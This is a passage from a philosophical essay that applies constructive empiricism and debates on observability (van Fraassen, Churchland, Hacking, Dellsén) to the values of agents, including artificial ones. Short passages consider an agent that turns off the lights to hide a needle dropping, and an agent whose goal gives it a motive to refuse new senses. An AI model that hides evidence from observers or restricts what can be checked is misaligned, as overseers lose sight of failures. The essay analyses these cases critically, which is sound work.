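An agent with literal values can want Schlick's idle nucleus to exist, which an agent whose values reduce to possible tests cannot. The two agents might also react differently to new instruments. If a physicist invents a better detector, the literal agent has a new way to find out about the same electron. If the other agent's goal is a fixed list of tests, adding tests that use the detector changes the goal. Schlick can reply that the list was endless from the start and already included every possible detector, but it is hard to see how anyone could say what belongs on such a list without relying on a theory of electrons, read literally.

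### Valuing something through its observable consequences

The claim that we can only value an electron "through" its observable consequences could mean two things. It could be about evidence. A physicist who wants the electron to stay in the trap watches the needle because she has no other way of finding out where the electron is, and realists do this too. The claim could also mean that the observable consequences are all that matters. Someone who takes this view of the trap wants only for the needle to be in its band.

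If someone offered each of them glue to fix the needle in place, the physicist would refuse, because she would lose her evidence and the electron would be no safer. The other person would have no reason to refuse unless he also disliked the needle being glued, which is itself observable. He is therefore an empiricist about value. The physicist is not, even if she watches the needle carefully, because she watches it for evidence about the electron.

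The closest thing in van Fraassen's work to empiricism about value is the aim he attributes to science, rather than his agnosticism. For any theory T, let A(M) be 1 if T is empirically adequate in world M and 0 if it isn't. Whether all the appearances fit into one of T's models depends only on the observable part of M, so A satisfies the definition of an observable-only value. Truth does not, because two worlds can be observably the same but differ in how many molecules a cylinder contains, as the two models of the gas do. So someone who wanted only empirically adequate theories from science would have observable-only values about science, and someone who wanted true theories would have literal ones.

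According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructive empiricists accept that simplicity and explanatory power are important guides in scientific work, but value them only insofar as they help produce theories that are empirically adequate and empirically strong. An agent who cares only about observable things can likewise treat talk of electrons as worth using as long as it helps keep the instrument needles where the agent wants them.

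Agnosticism affects an agent's credences but not its utilities. An agnostic can want the electron to be safe. A gnostic about electrons can also be an empiricist about their value. For example, a factory owner can be certain that there are electrons in his circuit boards and care only about whether the boards work.

Van Fraassen's reasons for giving science a modest aim don't obviously carry over to values. He wrote in 1980 that asserting a theory's empirical adequacy is much weaker than asserting its truth, and that going no further than empirical adequacy "delivers us from metaphysics". But someone who wants an electron to stay in a trap hasn't asserted anything, so she hasn't risked being wrong. Van Fraassen also can't easily object that a goal is pointless if one can never check whether one has reached it, since nobody can ever fully check empirical adequacy either.

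An argument for empiricism about value would have to be about value itself. The most natural one, that nothing can matter unless it makes a difference to somebody's experience, would rule out too much for someone with observable-only values, because the pebble in the trench makes no difference to anybody's experience. Observable-only values stand between literal and input-only values much as empirical adequacy stands between truth and mere agreement with what people have actually observed. Van Fraassen rejected a more modest aim for science than empirical adequacy because it would not make sense of experiments. The corresponding reason for holding observable-only values would be that they are the most modest values that make sense of what people evidently care about. That isn't clearly true, particularly if other people's pain counts as unobservable.

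### Parfit's stranger

People evidently do care about things that make no difference to their own experience. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to be cured. Much later, when he has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured. (Some later writers call this the case of the stranger on the train, although there is no train in this version.)

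Parfit used the case against the theory that what is best for a person is whatever best fulfils all of that person's desires. That theory implies that the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. He did not deny that the cure fulfils his desire. His objection depends on this, because otherwise the theory wouldn't count the cure as good for him. So even a philosopher who thinks the cure does him no good can accept that it is what he wanted.

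Under the definitions above, worlds with and without the cure can have the same I(M) for Parfit, so his desire is not input-only. It is still observable-only, because people can observe that the stranger has recovered. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* attributes to the philosopher Shelly Kagan the example of wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. This desire is not observable-only, because one atom more or less in a distant star could change whether the number is prime without changing anything observable. *Hidden Desires* (2022) groups both wishes together as "remote" desires, whose objects seem too unrelated to a person's life to affect how well it goes. That grouping is reasonable for questions about well-being, but it leaves out the difference that an empiricist about value can have the wish about the stranger but not the one about the atoms.

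Parfit's Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count, seems to allow that someone can benefit when a desire of this sort comes true. Parfit imagined an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is not bad for the exile on the Success Theory, because his wish that their lives go well isn't really about his own life. But it is bad for him if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he strongly wanted to be a successful parent and turns out not to have been one. Parfit thought that a Success Theorist should say the same even if it all happens after the exile's death. His examples concern things people could observe, but the theory doesn't seem to require this. A physicist who devoted her career to keeping one electron in a trap would have had a less successful life if the electron escaped,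 even in world B.

*Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* rejects this way of drawing the line. It considers an author in a repressive country whose manuscript is smuggled abroad, where readers admire it, but who never hears the news. His desire was about his own life, but according to the paper he is no better off. It proposes instead that people benefit from a fulfilled desire only while they are aware that it is fulfilled. Awareness, as the paper defines it, is a kind of knowledge and entails belief. An agnostic doesn't believe that the electron is in the trap, so she can't be aware that it is. Oddly, on this view, she can't benefit from her wish coming true unless she starts to believe in electrons.

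One of the paper's arguments for the awareness requirement is that someone who rejects it should be happy to take a dollar to forget that all her desires are satisfied. The obvious reply is that people usually also want to know whether they have got what they wanted, and she would be giving that up. The paper's objection is that this reply implies the wrong amount of well-being. If a person's wish about the atoms comes true but she never learns of it, her satisfied wish and her frustrated desire to know would together leave her with a middling level of well-being, when intuitively she has gained nothing.

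That dispute is about what benefits people, whereas a utility function in decision theory represents only what they want. Suppose Parfit could choose between a world where the stranger recovers but Parfit forgets about it, and a world where the stranger dies but Parfit goes on believing that he recovered. If Parfit cared about the stranger, he would choose the recovery, even if he gained nothing from it.

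### Tables, particles and the closure problem

An empiricist about value must be able to separate the observable part of the world from the rest, and physics seems to make this difficult. If a table is a cloud of particles, it may seem impossible to value the table without valuing the particles. This is a version of the closure problem for constructive empiricism, which Friedman raised about belief and which we met earlier with the pressure of a gas. Rochefort-Maranda (2011), in *Constructive Empiricism and the Closure Problem*, collected several examples from other philosophers. A table is a swarm of electrons, protons and neutrons, so there are electrons. The Sun is a gigantic, continuously exploding hydrogen bomb, so there are hydrogen atoms. This is a VHF receiver, so there are high-frequency electromagnetic waves. In each case a constructive empiricist seems committed to the claim about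 the observable thing. If people also believe whatever they know to follow from their beliefs, she will believe in the unobservable things too.

The corresponding argument about values is weaker, because people can want something without wanting everything they know it implies. A patient who wants to recover from her illness knows that recovery requires having been ill, but she doesn't want to have been ill. Similarly, someone can want to keep her grandmother's table and be convinced that it is made of electrons, protons and neutrons, yet have no feelings about electrons. She will want the particles to hold together, but only because the table would otherwise fall apart.

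A more serious worry is that the closure problem undermines the definition of observable-only values. The table belongs to the observable part of the world, so if it is a swarm of particles, E(M) apparently contains particles, and two worlds that differ in the particles of their tables can't have the same observable part. A wish about those particles would then count as observable-only. Van Fraassen's structural account of empirical adequacy suggests a solution. We can count two observable parts as the same if they are isomorphic in their observable properties and relations. A world whose tables consist of particles can then have the same observable part as a world whose tables consist of some continuous stuff, provided that the tables look, feel and behave the same.

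Rochefort-Maranda's own solution, for people who don't want to rely on that account, starts from an idea of the philosopher Stephen Yablo's. Suppose numbers don't exist. Then "the number of dragons is 0" is strictly false, but part of what it conveys, that there are no dragons, is true. Roughly, one proposition is part of another if the other implies it and anything that would make the part true is included in something that would make the whole true. So "the grass is green" is part of "the grass is green and snow is white". But "the grass is green or snow is white" follows from "the grass is green" without being part of it, because the whiteness of snow would make the "or" sentence true and has nothing to do with the grass. A constructive empiricist can say, for convenience, that the table is a swarm of particles and assert only the part of this that concerns the observable table. It seems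 just as possible to want only part of what a sentence describes. The owner of a radio may ask a repairer to make sure it picks up VHF signals when all she wants is to hear the news.

The wording of a goal is therefore a poor guide to the kind of value behind it. *Constructive Empiricism and the Closure Problem* points out that there may be no way to state what a theory implies about observable things without mentioning unobservable ones, so people with observable-only values may have to express them in the vocabulary of physics. Asking about specific cases is better, but it requires care. The owner of the table would probably mind if a thief replaced it with a copy that nobody could ever tell from the original, but this doesn't show that she cares about particles. The theft is observable even if nobody observes it, so worlds with and without it differ observably. To test for literal values,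 we would have to ask whether she minds what the table is made of when the alternatives agree about everything observable in its whole history. Most people probably wouldn't mind.

It is also unclear what the right test would be for some goals. In a note to the 2001 paper, van Fraassen asked whether a theory that is right about the observable part of the world must be right about whether mountaintops are electrically charged during a thunderstorm. Mountaintops are observable, but he thought that one must first ask whether "x is electrically charged" implies that there are unobservable objects, and that this depends on the language in which one says it. A climber who hopes that the mountaintop isn't charged might therefore have either literal or observable-only values, depending on what she means by "charged", although she would presumably be satisfied if she avoided lightning.

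## Where observation ends, and agents with other senses

Someone with observable-only values has to know which things are observable, and philosophers have disputed van Fraassen's answer since the 1980s. His test is unaided perception, so the moons of Jupiter count as observable because astronauts could see them from nearby. A flying horse also counts as observable, and Monton and van Fraassen repeat his remark that this is why we are so sure there aren't any. Van Fraassen admits that "observable" is vague, but he thinks a vague distinction is good enough if it has clear cases on both sides.

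### Churchland's objections and the epistemic community

Paul Churchland complained in 1985 that this test treats size and distance differently for no good reason. Humans can change where they are but not how big they are, so a distant moon counts as observable and a virus on one's sleeve does not. Churchland thought that such an accident of human biology could not support a distinction as important as van Fraassen's. Van Fraassen replied that he was not claiming any deep difference between moons and viruses. The limits of our senses should affect our opinions about science, he wrote, because experience is our only legitimate source of information about the world. (He called this statement into question in 2002.)

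That reply is less helpful to someone who values only observable things. If she cares about a pebble in an ocean trench but not about the virus on her sleeve, Churchland can ask her why size should matter. The source of her information about the virus may give her reason to be cautious in what she believes about it, but not to be indifferent to what happens to it.

Churchland also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope in place of the left eye. They would presumably say that they see viruses, and a human who presses an eye to an electron microscope seems to be in the same position. Van Fraassen answered that "observable" means observable to us, and that "us" means our epistemic community, the group whose science is in question. Viruses become observable if we accept the humanoids as members. Otherwise viruses stay unobservable, and we will describe the humanoids as reliable indicators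 of whatever a human with an electron microscope reliably indicates. He allowed that dolphins, extraterrestrials or the products of genetic engineering might one day join the community. In *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, Gava (2024) says that if one baby girl can hear a sound at 22,000 hertz, above the normal human limit of about 20,000, that sound is observable for everybody.

André Kukla objected in 1996 that van Fraassen can't leave membership in the community so open. Unless the community is permanently closed to newcomers, he argued, there will be no class of claims that people can never come to believe by observation. But constructive empiricism seems to need only a line between what is observable and what isn't at any given time, not a permanent class of such claims.

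However, moving the line between observable and unobservable has odd results for values. A woman who wants a certain virus to keep its shape has literal values today. If the humanoids join our epistemic community tomorrow, her wish becomes observable-only, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

### Grids, microscopes and rainbows

Ian Hacking described a machine that makes grids of the same shape in many sizes. People can see the larger grids with the naked eye. The smallest appear only under a microscope, where they look the same shape as the others. Hacking thought it would be unreasonable to doubt that they have this shape, since the machine made them that way and microscopes that work by a dozen unrelated physical processes all show the same shape.

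Van Fraassen replied that Hacking assumes what is in dispute when he says the machine made the tiny grids that way. The agreement between microscopes supports Hacking only if persistent similarities must have a true explanation, which van Fraassen denies. He also suggested that microscopists might have calibrated some instruments against others, which would make their agreement less surprising. These replies show that one can consistently stay agnostic about the smallest grids. They don't show that agnosticism is the more sensible attitude, but van Fraassen didn't need them to.

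Suppose the machine's owner has observable-only values and will pay to have scratches polished out. She will pay to polish a grid just large enough to see but not one slightly too small, even if the scratches have the same shape. Since "observable" is vague, there is no exact size at which her concern stops. If somebody looks at a tiny scratched grid through a microscope, the scratch shows up in the image, and she can mind how the image looks. Much of the microscopic world can therefore matter to her indirectly, but only where somebody has pointed an instrument at it.

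This assumes that what people see in a microscope is an image. Paul Teller disagreed. He accepted that scientists have to interpret the output of many instruments, but argued that someone using an optical microscope thinks she sees the paramecium, a single-celled organism, as directly as she would see a cat. Van Fraassen replied that her conviction depends on the set-up. If the microscope is connected to a projector, she will readily agree that she is looking at an image on the wall.

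He then compared microscope images with rainbows and reflections. Two people who look at a rainbow from different places locate it in different parts of the sky, so it can't be a coloured arch in one place. But it isn't a private hallucination either, because cameras record it and the angle between sun, cloud and viewer is always 42 degrees. Van Fraassen called such things "public hallucinations". Some of them, such as the reflection of a tree in a pond, are pictures of real things. We know this about the reflection because we can also look at the tree and check how the positions of tree, reflection and viewer are related. With a paramecium, we can look only at the image, so we have to postulate the corresponding relations. In a blog post, Feser (2026) presents van Fraassen as grouping microscope images with reflections, as images of real things. Van Fraassen's position in 2001 was more agnostic,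 since he held that people may leave open whether a microscope image is a picture of anything real.

Marc Alspector-Kelly argued in 2004 that the comparison proves too much. Someone who looks straight at a tree also postulates a relation between the tree, her visual experience and the position of her body, so if the microscope gives her only an image, her eyes do too. Martin Kusch replied in 2015 that visual experiences can't be photographed, so they are not public in the way that rainbows are. A constructive empiricist can also deny that there is any image-like thing between a person and the tree she sees, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view of perception would need some independent support.

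Alspector-Kelly had a further argument that seems harder to answer. Van Fraassen leaves it to science to determine what humans can observe, and according to science, electron microscopes provide reliable information, much as eyes do. Kusch answered that understanding what people see with an electron microscope requires a theory of the microscope as well as the theory of eyes needed to understand what they see unaided. A cautious empiricist will rely on as little theory as she can. This is a reasonable defence of where van Fraassen draws the line for humans, although it makes the line depend on how cautious one wants to be.

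Van Fraassen did not insist on exactly where observation ends. He wrote in 2001 that he wouldn't mind much if people counted optical microscopes as extending observation, as long as they agreed with him about electron microscopes. Otávio Bueno, another constructive empiricist, counts some microscope detections as observations. Dellsén's *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, to which Gava replied in a paper with the same main title, concludes that the line is a free parameter of constructive empiricism. A philosopher of science can leave the line unsettled without much trouble, but an agent whose values concern only observable things may need to settle it before deciding whether to drain a pond full of paramecia.

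### Whose senses count for an artificial agent

Kusch's defence relies on the naked eye as the simplest case. An artificial agent whose only inputs come from instruments has no such case. Suppose the agent with the trap receives signals from a camera and a thermometer. For a human, the camera is an addition to the eye that calls for extra theory, whereas the agent's camera serves as its eye.

Van Fraassen's treatment of the humanoids suggests that people might regard such an agent as a complicated measuring instrument, in which case what is observable depends on human senses. Or they might admit it to their community, in which case anything it can observe becomes observable too. One might also treat the agent as a community of its own, so that "observable" in its goals means observable to it.

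The choice can change the agent's utilities. For any community K, let E_K(M) be the part of world M that K can observe. Suppose the agent wants everything observable to fit with the electron being in the trap, with utility 10 if everything observable fits and 0 otherwise. The table covers the three worlds from the previous section, and temperatures are assumed to be the same in all of them.

| Members of K | A: the electron stays | B: it escapes and humans could perceive no difference | C: it escapes and the needle drops |
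|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Humans and beings who perceive single electrons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only an agent that senses nothing but temperature | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In every row, the agent has observable-only values and the same sentence states its goal. In B, it succeeds by human standards but fails once the community includes beings who perceive electrons.

Such changes don't affect other goals. If a community gains members and loses none, E_K(M) can only grow. Two worlds that look the same to the larger community therefore look the same to the smaller one, so an agent whose values are observable-only for the smaller community ranks them equally. This means that a utility function that is observable-only for humans is also observable-only for humans and newcomers together. For example, an agent that wants the needle in its band can keep its utilities unchanged whoever joins.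 The agent in the table can't, because its goal depends on what counts as observable.

It is also unclear what an artificial agent observes. If engineers wire an electrode in the trap to the agent, it might be said to observe the electron, the current in the wire or only the numbers in its memory. Van Fraassen rejected the human version of the last option, on which people observe only sense-data, the private items that some philosophers take us to be directly aware of. He thought that sense-data were inventions of armchair psychology. If one treats the agent in the same way, it observes things outside itself, and its observable-only values don't become input-only ones. The parallel isn't exact, however, because the numbers in a computer's memory aren't private, and anyone can print them out.

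Dellsén mentions a proposal by Adam Toon that bears on the electrode. Some philosophers hold that a mind can extend into the notebooks and phones we rely on. Toon suggested that minds might extend into scientific instruments too, and that constructive empiricists should adopt an "empiricism for cyborgs" on which the limits of observation depend on the instruments our minds currently include. It is disputable whether a microscope is ever part of a person's mind. A built-in sensor seems more naturally part of an artificial agent, but then an engineer could change what is observable to the agent by plugging in a detector.

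### Observed and observable

Peter Railton called the view that science stops at what people actually observe "manifestationalism". Monton and van Fraassen objected that, on this view, scientists would have no reason to produce new phenomena. According to Gava, nobody holds it.

Gideon Rosen illustrated the problem in 1994 with an archaeologist whose theory fits all the Etruscan urns found so far. She alone has permission to dig in the last unexplored patch of ground, and she could also destroy it. If science aims only to fit what people actually observe, as manifestationalism holds, she should destroy the site, because her theory will then fit every urn that anyone ever observes. If science aims at empirical adequacy, destroying the site doesn't help her, since the buried urns are observable whether or not anyone digs them up. Jamin Asay and Seth Bordner have objected that manifestationalism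 doesn't tell scientists what to do. Dellsén answers that the view is still objectionable because it implies that destroying the site would serve the aim of science.

The same difference arises for values. An agent that wants nobody to observe the needle outside its band could turn off the lights when the needle is about to drop. An agent that wants the needle to stay in its band gains nothing by doing this, because the needle would still drop. This seems a good reason to prefer observable-only values to values about what people actually observe, at least for anyone who doesn't want the agent to destroy evidence.

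James Ladyman pointed out in 2000 that constructive empiricism may have a similar weakness. Suppose scientists could create laboratory conditions that have never occurred before and will never occur again. Empirical adequacy concerns only *actual* phenomena, so if nobody runs the experiment, the theory has no phenomenon to fit, and the scientists seem to have no reason to run it. Monton and van Fraassen reply that the experiment would make the phenomenon actual, and that a theory that correctly predicted the phenomenon would then be empirically stronger. A new phenomenon may also count against a rival theory or rule out hypotheses about what happens outside the laboratory. These are good reasons to run experiments, but they all depend on scientists wanting something besides an empirically adequate theory. Someone who already had such a theory and wanted only to keep it adequate would have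 some reason not to run the experiment.

### Ladyman's modal objection

Ladyman's main objection was that whether something is observable depends on facts about what is possible. If we call a pebble that nobody will ever see observable, we mean that someone *would* see it if she were there. Van Fraassen thinks the truth of such statements depends on what the speaker holds fixed, as the example of Tom and the fuse showed, but he needs observability to be an objective matter. If he accepts objective facts about what would happen, he seems to be a realist about possibilities. Ladyman thought it would be bizarre to believe in unrealised possibilities while doubting electrons.

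Monton and van Fraassen answer that context determines who belongs to the community for which something is "observable", and the rest is an ordinary empirical matter. They describe a neighbour of van Fraassen's who researched for the Canadian armed forces whether a gun's flash is visible at night within rifle range. He was looking for the ranges of brightness and duration that make a flash visible under given conditions of humidity and ambient light. A flash actually has these features even if nobody is there to see it, so the research did not have to describe other possible worlds.

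Ladyman replied in 2004 that such a report covers flashes nobody sees only if the link between brightness and visibility is an objective law of nature, and not just a pattern in the flashes people have tested. Van Fraassen doesn't believe in such laws. In 2007, Paul Dicken suggested that constructive empiricists could avoid this problem by treating statements about what people would observe as they treat the rest of science, accepting them without believing them.

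An agent with observable-only values can avoid much of this dispute. Its designer can use the researcher's results to specify flashes above a certain brightness and duration. The agent's utilities will then depend on features of actual flashes, and it needs no view about what anyone would have seen. If the researcher was wrong about human eyesight, the agent will care about some flashes that nobody could see, or neglect some that people could, but better measurements would correct this mistake. An agent whose values reduce to possible tests can't avoid the dispute in this way.

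### Dellsén's argument about extending the senses

Dellsén argues that Rosen's objection to manifestationalism also works against constructive empiricism. A community can extend its senses by admitting members who perceive more ("epistemic immigration") or by improving the senses of its existing members ("epistemic upgrading"). Suppose that scientists can admit beings who perceive electromagnetic fields as easily as humans see light. A theory of electromagnetism that was empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable, might be wrong about the fields. Once the newcomers joined, the fields would be observable and the theory would no longer be empirically adequate, though neither had changed. Constructive empiricism therefore implies that scientists have a reason to keep the newcomers out. A realist has no such reason, because admitting them would not make a true theory false.

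Dellsén finds this implausible as a description of science. If scientists saw a risk here, they would spend money finding out exactly where the limits of observation lie, to avoid crossing them. He also thinks it is bad advice.

One could reply that wider senses turn science into a different enterprise, so success before the change isn't comparable with success after it. Dellsén likens this to changing the rules of chess so that stalemate counts as checkmate. Even if this is strictly a different game, a player who knows that the next tournament will use the new rule should prepare for it. Likewise, scientists who want to succeed will care about the standard that will apply to them later.

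Or one could say that science has a second aim, which is to make more things observable. Dellsén thinks a realist can explain this aim better, because observing more things helps people find true theories about them, whereas a constructive empiricist has to add the aim without explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Fraassen's 2024 reply appeals to further aims, such as finding theories with greater scope. Since people commonly want theories to cover more, adding such aims seems less arbitrary than Dellsén suggests.

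Van Fraassen also denied that newcomers threaten a theory's adequacy. He distinguished four cases, according to whether the old members can reproduce the newcomers' reports with instruments and whether the theory can accommodate the reports. If the theory can accommodate them, there is no threat, whether or not instruments can reproduce them. If the theory conflicts with reports that instruments can reproduce, the old members could have found the conflict themselves. If it conflicts with reports that no instrument can reproduce, van Fraassen thinks the old members may reasonably decline to treat those reports as observations.

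Two of these answers are open to doubt. The old members may never have built the instruments that could have revealed a conflict, in which case there would be no readings to contradict the theory. In the last case, the old members protect their theory by refusing to count the newcomers as observers, which is uncomfortably close to what Dellsén predicted. To be fair, they would also have to refuse to count reports that agree with the theory when no instrument can reproduce them.

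Gava defends van Fraassen differently, arguing that nobody will ever know that a theory is empirically adequate, and that any theory we have is extremely unlikely to be. Gava compares scientists who avoid new senses for fear of making an adequate theory inadequate to a mayor who moves a statue under a shelter to protect it from meteorites, and adds that a realist could equally worry about wasting money on tests of a theory that happens to be true. The comparison with realism isn't quite right, because testing a true theory doesn't make it false, whereas gaining a new sense can make an adequate theory inadequate. But the point about probability is good, and it explains why scientists don't behave as Dellsén says they should if van Fraassen is right.

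It is less reassuring about agents, whose goals can be much more modest than an empirically adequate theory of electromagnetism. Suppose again that the trap has a 0.3 chance of leaking unnoticed, that successfully keeping the electron there is worth 10, and that moving it to a safe trap is worth 8. Someone offers the agent a new sense that would count as observation and reveal a faulty trap in time to move the electron. The table gives the expected utility of the best policy for three agents.

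| What the agent wants | Without the new sense | With the new sense |
|---|---|---|
| The electron in the trap | 8 | 9.4 |
| The needle in its band | 10 | 10 |
| Everything observable to fit with the electron's being in the trap | 10 | 9.4 |

With the new sense, the agent that wants the electron in the trap moves it only if the trap is faulty, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Without the sense, its best option is to move the electron regardless, which gives 8. The agent that cares about the needle is indifferent to having the sense. The third agent is better off without it, because if nobody can observe a leak, it can leave the electron alone and be sure of 10. It couldn't get the same result by having the sense and not using it, since things are observable whether or not anyone looks.

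An agent with observable-only values therefore has a motive to keep its senses narrow if its goal refers to whatever is observable, but otherwise needn't have one. Dellsén wonders whether constructive empiricists could escape his argument by counting as observable anything the community can observe at any time. That wouldn't remove the third agent's motive, because if it can permanently prevent the new sense, the electron will never be observable. Restricting its goal to what present-day humans can observe would help with a new sense organ, but not with a detector whose display humans can read. One could instead give the agent a separate wish to observe more, worth at least 0.6 here. The agent that wants the electron itself to stay in the trap doesn't need this addition, because the new sense already helps it get what it wants.

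## Realist arguments for belief, and what they give an agent that values unobservables

Until the agent that wants the electron in the trap can sense electrons, it depends on a theory connecting the needle to the electron. An agent that cares only about the needle needs that theory to be right only about needles. Realist arguments for believing in unobservable entities therefore matter most to an agent with literal values. Such an agent might want them to provide assurance that its goal has content (which van Fraassen already grants), a reason for high credence that there is an electron to protect, or some prospect that its goal will survive when physicists change their theories.

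### The miracle argument

Hilary Putnam wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Bastianelli, in *Putnam's no Miracles Argument*, counts this among Putnam's best-known sentences. In *What Is "Realism"?*, Putnam (1975) argued that if there are no electrons, positivists cannot explain why calculations about electrons correctly predict what people observe. If there are electrons, he argued, the natural explanation is that physicists have a partly true account of how electrons behave.

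Van Fraassen replied in 1980 that the success of current theories wouldn't surprise a Darwinian. Theories compete fiercely and scientists discard the ones that fail, so the survivors are those that captured actual regularities in nature. A theory can do that without being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that this explains why scientists have successful theories but not why any particular theory succeeds. Similarly, a choir's policy of admitting only people who sing in tune explains why all its members can, but not how any one of them does it.

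Van Fraassen's reply is reassuring for an agent that values only observable things, because competition selects theories for correct predictions about observables, which are what the agent needs. It is less reassuring for an agent that wants an electron to stay in place, because a theory that was right about instrument readings but wrong about electrons would have survived just as well.

Putnam also drew on a more detailed argument by the philosopher Richard Boyd. When physicists replace a theory, they usually look for one that contains the old laws as a limiting case, as Einstein's theory of gravity contains Newton's. There are many other ways to keep the old theory's correct predictions, and preserving its laws is often the hardest. Yet the strategy has led to important discoveries, including Neptune and the positron. Boyd explains this success by arguing that the terms of a mature science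 typically refer to real things and its laws are typically approximately true. If he is right, the agent gets a reason for high credence and some stability, since whatever replaces the present theory will probably still be about electrons.

Several philosophers have objected that the miracle argument commits the base-rate fallacy. To work out how likely she is to have a disease, someone who tests positive needs to know how common the disease is as well as the test's error rates. Suppose, similarly, that approximately true theories always succeed and that one in ten of the others succeeds too. If half of all candidate theories are approximately true, a successful theory has about a 91 per cent chance of being approximately true. If only one in a hundred is, the chance falls to about 9 per cent, and nobody knows the real proportion.

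John Worrall replies that this misrepresents the argument by putting it in terms of probabilities. He may be right, but an agent that maximises expected utility needs a probability before it can decide whether to move the electron, so his reply isn't much help to it.

### Inference to the best explanation

Chakravartty and van Fraassen (2018) point out in *What is Scientific Realism?* that someone who agrees with Putnam still has no belief in any particular theory. To get one, she needs inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should infer the truth of whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. People seem to follow this rule all the time. In van Fraassen's own example, he hears scratching in the wall, his cheese disappears, and he concludes that a mouse has moved in.

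But he pointed out that people might be following a different rule, on which they believe only that the best explanation is empirically adequate. The two rules agree about the mouse, which is observable, and disagree about electrons, so everyday reasoning doesn't show which of them people follow. (He didn't endorse the second rule either.)

He also doubted that explanatory power is a sign of truth. Newton's theory of gravity explains the tides and Bohr's atomic theory explained the hydrogen spectrum, although nobody now thinks either theory is true. A 2007 experiment by Tania Lombrozo, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this doubt. She asked people to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or a combination of two. Most participants preferred the single disease until she told them that the combination was ten times as common. The preference for simple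 explanations evidently doesn't track probability very well, at least in untrained people.

Even someone who ranks explanations perfectly can choose only among those she has thought of. As van Fraassen put it in 1989, her favourite may be "the best of a bad lot". An agent that has considered three theories of the trap should therefore keep some of its credence for theories that nobody has proposed. It isn't clear how much, and a realist and a sceptic would presumably disagree about the amount.

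The bad-lot objection applies to claims about observable things too. If every theory scientists have thought of might be false, every one might also be empirically inadequate. Norton also cites van Fraassen's later description of empiricism as a refusal to meet certain demands for explanation, together with dissatisfaction with explanations that postulate things not evident in experience. If that attitude rests on scepticism about induction, as Norton thinks, an agent who values only observable things has no advantage here. Someone who believes in induction can still resist the inference to electrons, but she needs more than the bad-lot objection to do so.

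Van Fraassen's most technical objection concerns people who raise their credence in a hypothesis because it explains well, over and above what the evidence supports. He argued that this bonus makes their credences incoherent. Suppose a physicist gives equal credence to two theories of a gas, one on which it consists of molecules and one on which it is a continuous fluid. An experiment has a 0.8 chance of a certain result if there are molecules and a 0.4 chance if there aren't. Her credence that the result will occur is therefore 0.6, and if it does occur, the rules of probability take her credence in molecules to

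(0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3

She plans to add a bonus, because molecules would explain the result so well, and go to 0.8 instead.

A bookmaker who knows her plan can exploit it. Before the experiment, he pays her $200 for a ticket that pays $300 if there are molecules, and they agree to cancel the sale if the result doesn't occur. He also offers her a bet that wins her $20 if the result occurs and loses her $30 if it doesn't. Both deals are fair by her present credences. If the result occurs, she values the ticket at $240 and buys it back at that price, so she loses $40 on the ticket, wins $20 on the bet, and is down $20 overall. If the result doesn't occur, they cancel the sale and she loses $30 on the bet. Nobody has to find out whether there are molecules to settle these deals, because she ends up with the ticket in both cases.

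This seems to rule out the bonus, at least for people who announce it in advance and will take any bet they regard as fair, but it doesn't rule out caring about explanation. If the physicist had started with a credence of 2/3 in molecules, because she expected the more explanatory theory to be true, the same result would have taken her to 0.8 without any bonus, and the bookmaker could not have exploited her. Van Fraassen's voluntarism implies that she could rationally start at 2/3, but also that a colleague could rationally start at 1/3. An agent that begins with high credence in electrons can therefore be coherent, but that is no reason for its designers to build it that way.

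### Hacking on what we can manipulate

Ian Hacking thought that realists had relied too much on theories and explanations. *Reference, Success and Entity Realism* quotes his suspicion that there can be no final argument for or against realism "at the level of representation". He wanted philosophers to look at what experimenters do. A friend had told him about a search for free quarks, particles with a third of the electron's charge, in which physicists changed the charge on a tiny ball of niobium by spraying it with positrons or electrons. *Representing and Intervening*, the London Review of Books' review of his 1983 book, says that Hacking dated his realism from that day. "So far as I'm concerned," he wrote, "if you can spray them then they are real."

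In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997, first published in the early 1980s), Hacking calls such entities "instruments not for thinking but for doing". His main example was a device that fires beams of polarised electrons, which physicists used to show that certain weak interactions violate left-right symmetry. He thought that people who use electrons to study something else can no longer regard electrons as hypothetical. They can still doubt most of what theories say about electrons, which is why this position is known as entity realism.

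Van Fraassen can describe the niobium experiment much as he described Millikan's. The physicists opened a source, the ball's motion changed, and they used a theory about electrons to predict the change. Saying that they sprayed the ball with electrons already uses the theory. Yetman (2023), in *Annotated bibliography*, reports a related objection from Sandell, who argued in 2010 that Hacking needs an independent reason for realism before he can attribute the data to something outside the instrument. Hacking's observation is probably better as an explanation of experimenters' confidence than as a justification for it.

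The manipulation argument might still seem to suit goals especially well, because an agent pursues a goal by intervening. An agent that can move electrons between traps and use them to charge and discharge other things has the sort of practical control that impressed Hacking. Its beliefs about electrons also make the most difference to what it achieves in these cases.

Hacking's examples match this agent's situation less closely than they seem to. In them, electrons are tools for investigating something else, whereas this agent is trying to look after the electron in the trap and may never use it for anything. Experience with other electrons could convince the agent that electrons exist and still leave it unsure whether this one has leaked out. An agent that cares only about needle readings can also carry out the same manipulations for their observable results, so success at manipulating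 electrons doesn't favour either kind of value.

Some goals also concern things that nobody can manipulate. Hacking accepted this limit on his argument in 1989 when he discussed gravitational lenses, massive objects that bend the light of whatever lies behind them. Astronomers can't manipulate these systems or observe them directly, and they usually explain them with incompatible models that are literally false. According to Yetman's summary of the paper, Hacking concluded that we can only be constructive empiricists about them. Dudley Shapere replied that Hacking had picked his data selectively, and Sandell replied that astronomers do manipulate the causal powers of what they study. If Hacking was right, someone who wants a distant lens to have a certain internal structure can't use manipulation to justify her belief in it. The belief also has little practical use for her, since she can't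 do anything about the lens.

### What the word "electron" refers to

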